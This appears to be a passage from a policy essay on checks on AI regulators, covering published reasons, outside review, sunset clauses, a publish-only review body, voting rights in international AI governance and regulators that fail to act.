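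**Published reasons** make it harder for a regulator or government to hide a favour. In Sweden, a council of senior judges called the Lagrådet publishes its opinion of proposed laws before parliament votes. The government can ignore the judges, but it has to do so openly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also proposes recording every action taken through controls on AI chips in logs that outsiders could audit. A developer could abuse a requirement to publish reasons by demanding more and more detail, and a regulator that expects a lawsuit might spend months perfecting its explanation.

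**Limits on the use of reported data** restrain a government that wants to use safety reports to spy on developers or punish its critics. Mehta suggests collecting as little sensitive data as possible and penalising officials who misuse it. A similar rule lets US Census Bureau officials use people's answers only for statistics. But Congress suspended an earlier version in 1942, and the government then used the bureau's data to help intern Japanese Americans. Such a limit protects developers only as long as legislators keep it. Developers could also use it to delay an investigation, by claiming that the overseer wanted their records for some other purpose.

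**Outside review** restrains a careless or captured overseer. People from outside Britain's Royal Mint have tested its coins for more than seven centuries in a ceremony called the Trial of the Pyx. Reviewers make mistakes too. In 1710 they found that gold coins made under Isaac Newton, who ran the Mint, were below standard, but Newton argued successfully that the gold they had used for comparison was too pure. Reviewers could recheck a sample of an AI regulator's decisions, though a developer might refuse to comply with a decision until the review was finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that someone would also have to check the reviewers, and that each new checker would need checking in turn.

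**Expiry dates** restrain a government that wants to keep emergency powers forever. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, and some of its surveillance powers were due to expire unless renewed. A 2015 deadline helped critics end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But expiry dates also help anyone who would benefit from having no law. AI developers, for example, could weaken oversight by persuading legislators to do nothing. If an AI law needed renewal every four years and each renewal had a 20% chance of failing, the law would have a 33% chance of surviving five renewals (0.8<sup>5</sup>).

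Combining several of these checks could cause long delays. Suppose a developer can demand an appeal, then an outside review, then a court case, and each takes three months. If an order to stop a model is suspended during that time, the developer gains nine months. A developer that releases a model every two months could release four more in that time. For dangerous models, it would be safer to keep the order in force during the reviews and compensate the developer if the overseer was wrong.

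### A small body that only publishes

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body with no power to stop or punish anyone. It would judge how developers, governments, investors and companies that use AI answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens if AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

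A good answer would include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a previously used or tested way to stop the system. An organisation could also admit that it had never tested one. The body would publish each answer with its own judgement and the organisation's response, but would not test models or certify them as safe.

The body would have five to seven members, including experts in AI safety, law and investment, and no one from a developer or fund it was judging. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them. The body would close if no developer or fund had taken part after two years.

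The members would answer mainly to one another, which would be dangerous in a powerful regulator but matters less in a body that can only publish. The funding looks more fragile. Developers and investors would pay into a common pool, and none could provide more than 20% of the money, so the pool would need at least five contributors. If one of five left, the other four would have to provide an average of 25% each, which would break the limit. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might benefit if the idea were adopted.

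Even so, the proposal is an easy way to find out whether anyone can stop a particular model. It needs no new law, and a developer that refused to answer would at least have to refuse publicly. But a named person who is able to shut the model down might still choose not to.

### Who gets a vote

Accountability also depends on who sits in the forum. So far, most countries have had little say in international AI governance. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none.

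| Design | Who would vote | Who would have little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying states | Member governments, perhaps with reserved board seats for leading AI states | Countries outside the agreement |
| Treaty inspectorate | The US and China, or the US and its allies | Most other countries |
| Licensed auditors | One country's legislators and officials | People abroad who use the same models |
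| Industry body | Developers, and perhaps some independent board members | Customers, workers and most governments |
| One international project | Nine founding countries with about 9% of the world's people | Everyone else |

The first argument for wider membership is fairness, because an accident with advanced AI could harm people in countries that had no part in building it. Members without frontier developers have less to gain from excusing an unsafe model. A body with many members can also cut a developer off from more markets.

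Countries excluded from one oversight body may join another. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares 15 AI initiatives and finds that China's planned organisation is the only one of its kind that combines open membership with an emphasis on development and national sovereignty. If most countries joined it while Western countries built a separate body, developers could play the two off against each other.

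Wider membership could also change what overseers look for. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts only two countries from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore, among the 11 members of the network of AI safety institutes. Counting Singapore is generous, since it is one of the world's richest countries. The paper also criticises the institutes for neglecting the effects of AI systems already in use. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls for independent oversight bodies that fairly represent countries outside the rich West.

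Chesterman gives a reason to doubt that votes alone would change much. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and a few states control the chips and the largest markets, so most countries could win a vote and still be unable to carry out the result. Powerful states can also buy support. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while that country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

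More members also make secrets harder to keep. If each country had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9% with nine countries and 86% with 193. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) lists fair representation and security among the main challenges for a global AI agency.

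A large organisation can still act quickly with suitable rules. The treaty banning chemical weapons has 193 members, but a 41-member council makes many of the decisions. If one country asks for an urgent inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, so the council can't block it by delaying. However, no country has ever asked for one, perhaps because accusing another government is politically risky.

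Groups within countries can also have votes. At the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards, each country has two votes for its government, one for employers and one for workers. An AI body could give votes to workers and patients. But in 2012 a dispute between employers and workers over the right to strike stopped one of the conference's main committees from examining any country's violations. Gomes proposes giving civil society groups formal seats, access to audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent reviewer. Regional bodies such as the African Union could check compliance, so that countries without advanced chips would have more control over the process.

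It makes sense to let many countries and affected groups vote on the rules while a small, trusted team handles secrets and emergencies. The voters could review the team's decisions and replace its members. This would be slower and less secure than leaving everything to a few powerful states, but those states would find it harder to rewrite the rules for their own benefit.

### When the overseer does nothing

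Most checks on overseers are easier to use against an order to stop a model than against a decision to let it run. A developer that loses money from an order knows about it and can hire lawyers, but people endangered by a model may never learn that a regulator approved it. American courts are also reluctant to make agencies enforce the law. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against death row prisoners who wanted the US drug regulator to act against the drugs used in lethal injections.

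Relying on appeals is a serious weakness if a developer and its home government both want to use a model that has failed a loss-of-control test, because neither will appeal against its approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and someone else to review those decisions. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

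An AI regulator could be required to record, within a week, why it did not block a model that failed a mandatory test. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let governments classify the contents of such a record but not hide its existence. A civil society group with the right to challenge decisions could then ask an independent reviewer to examine the record. The home government would find it harder to pressure a reviewer from another country, but it would also be less willing to show that reviewer the evidence.
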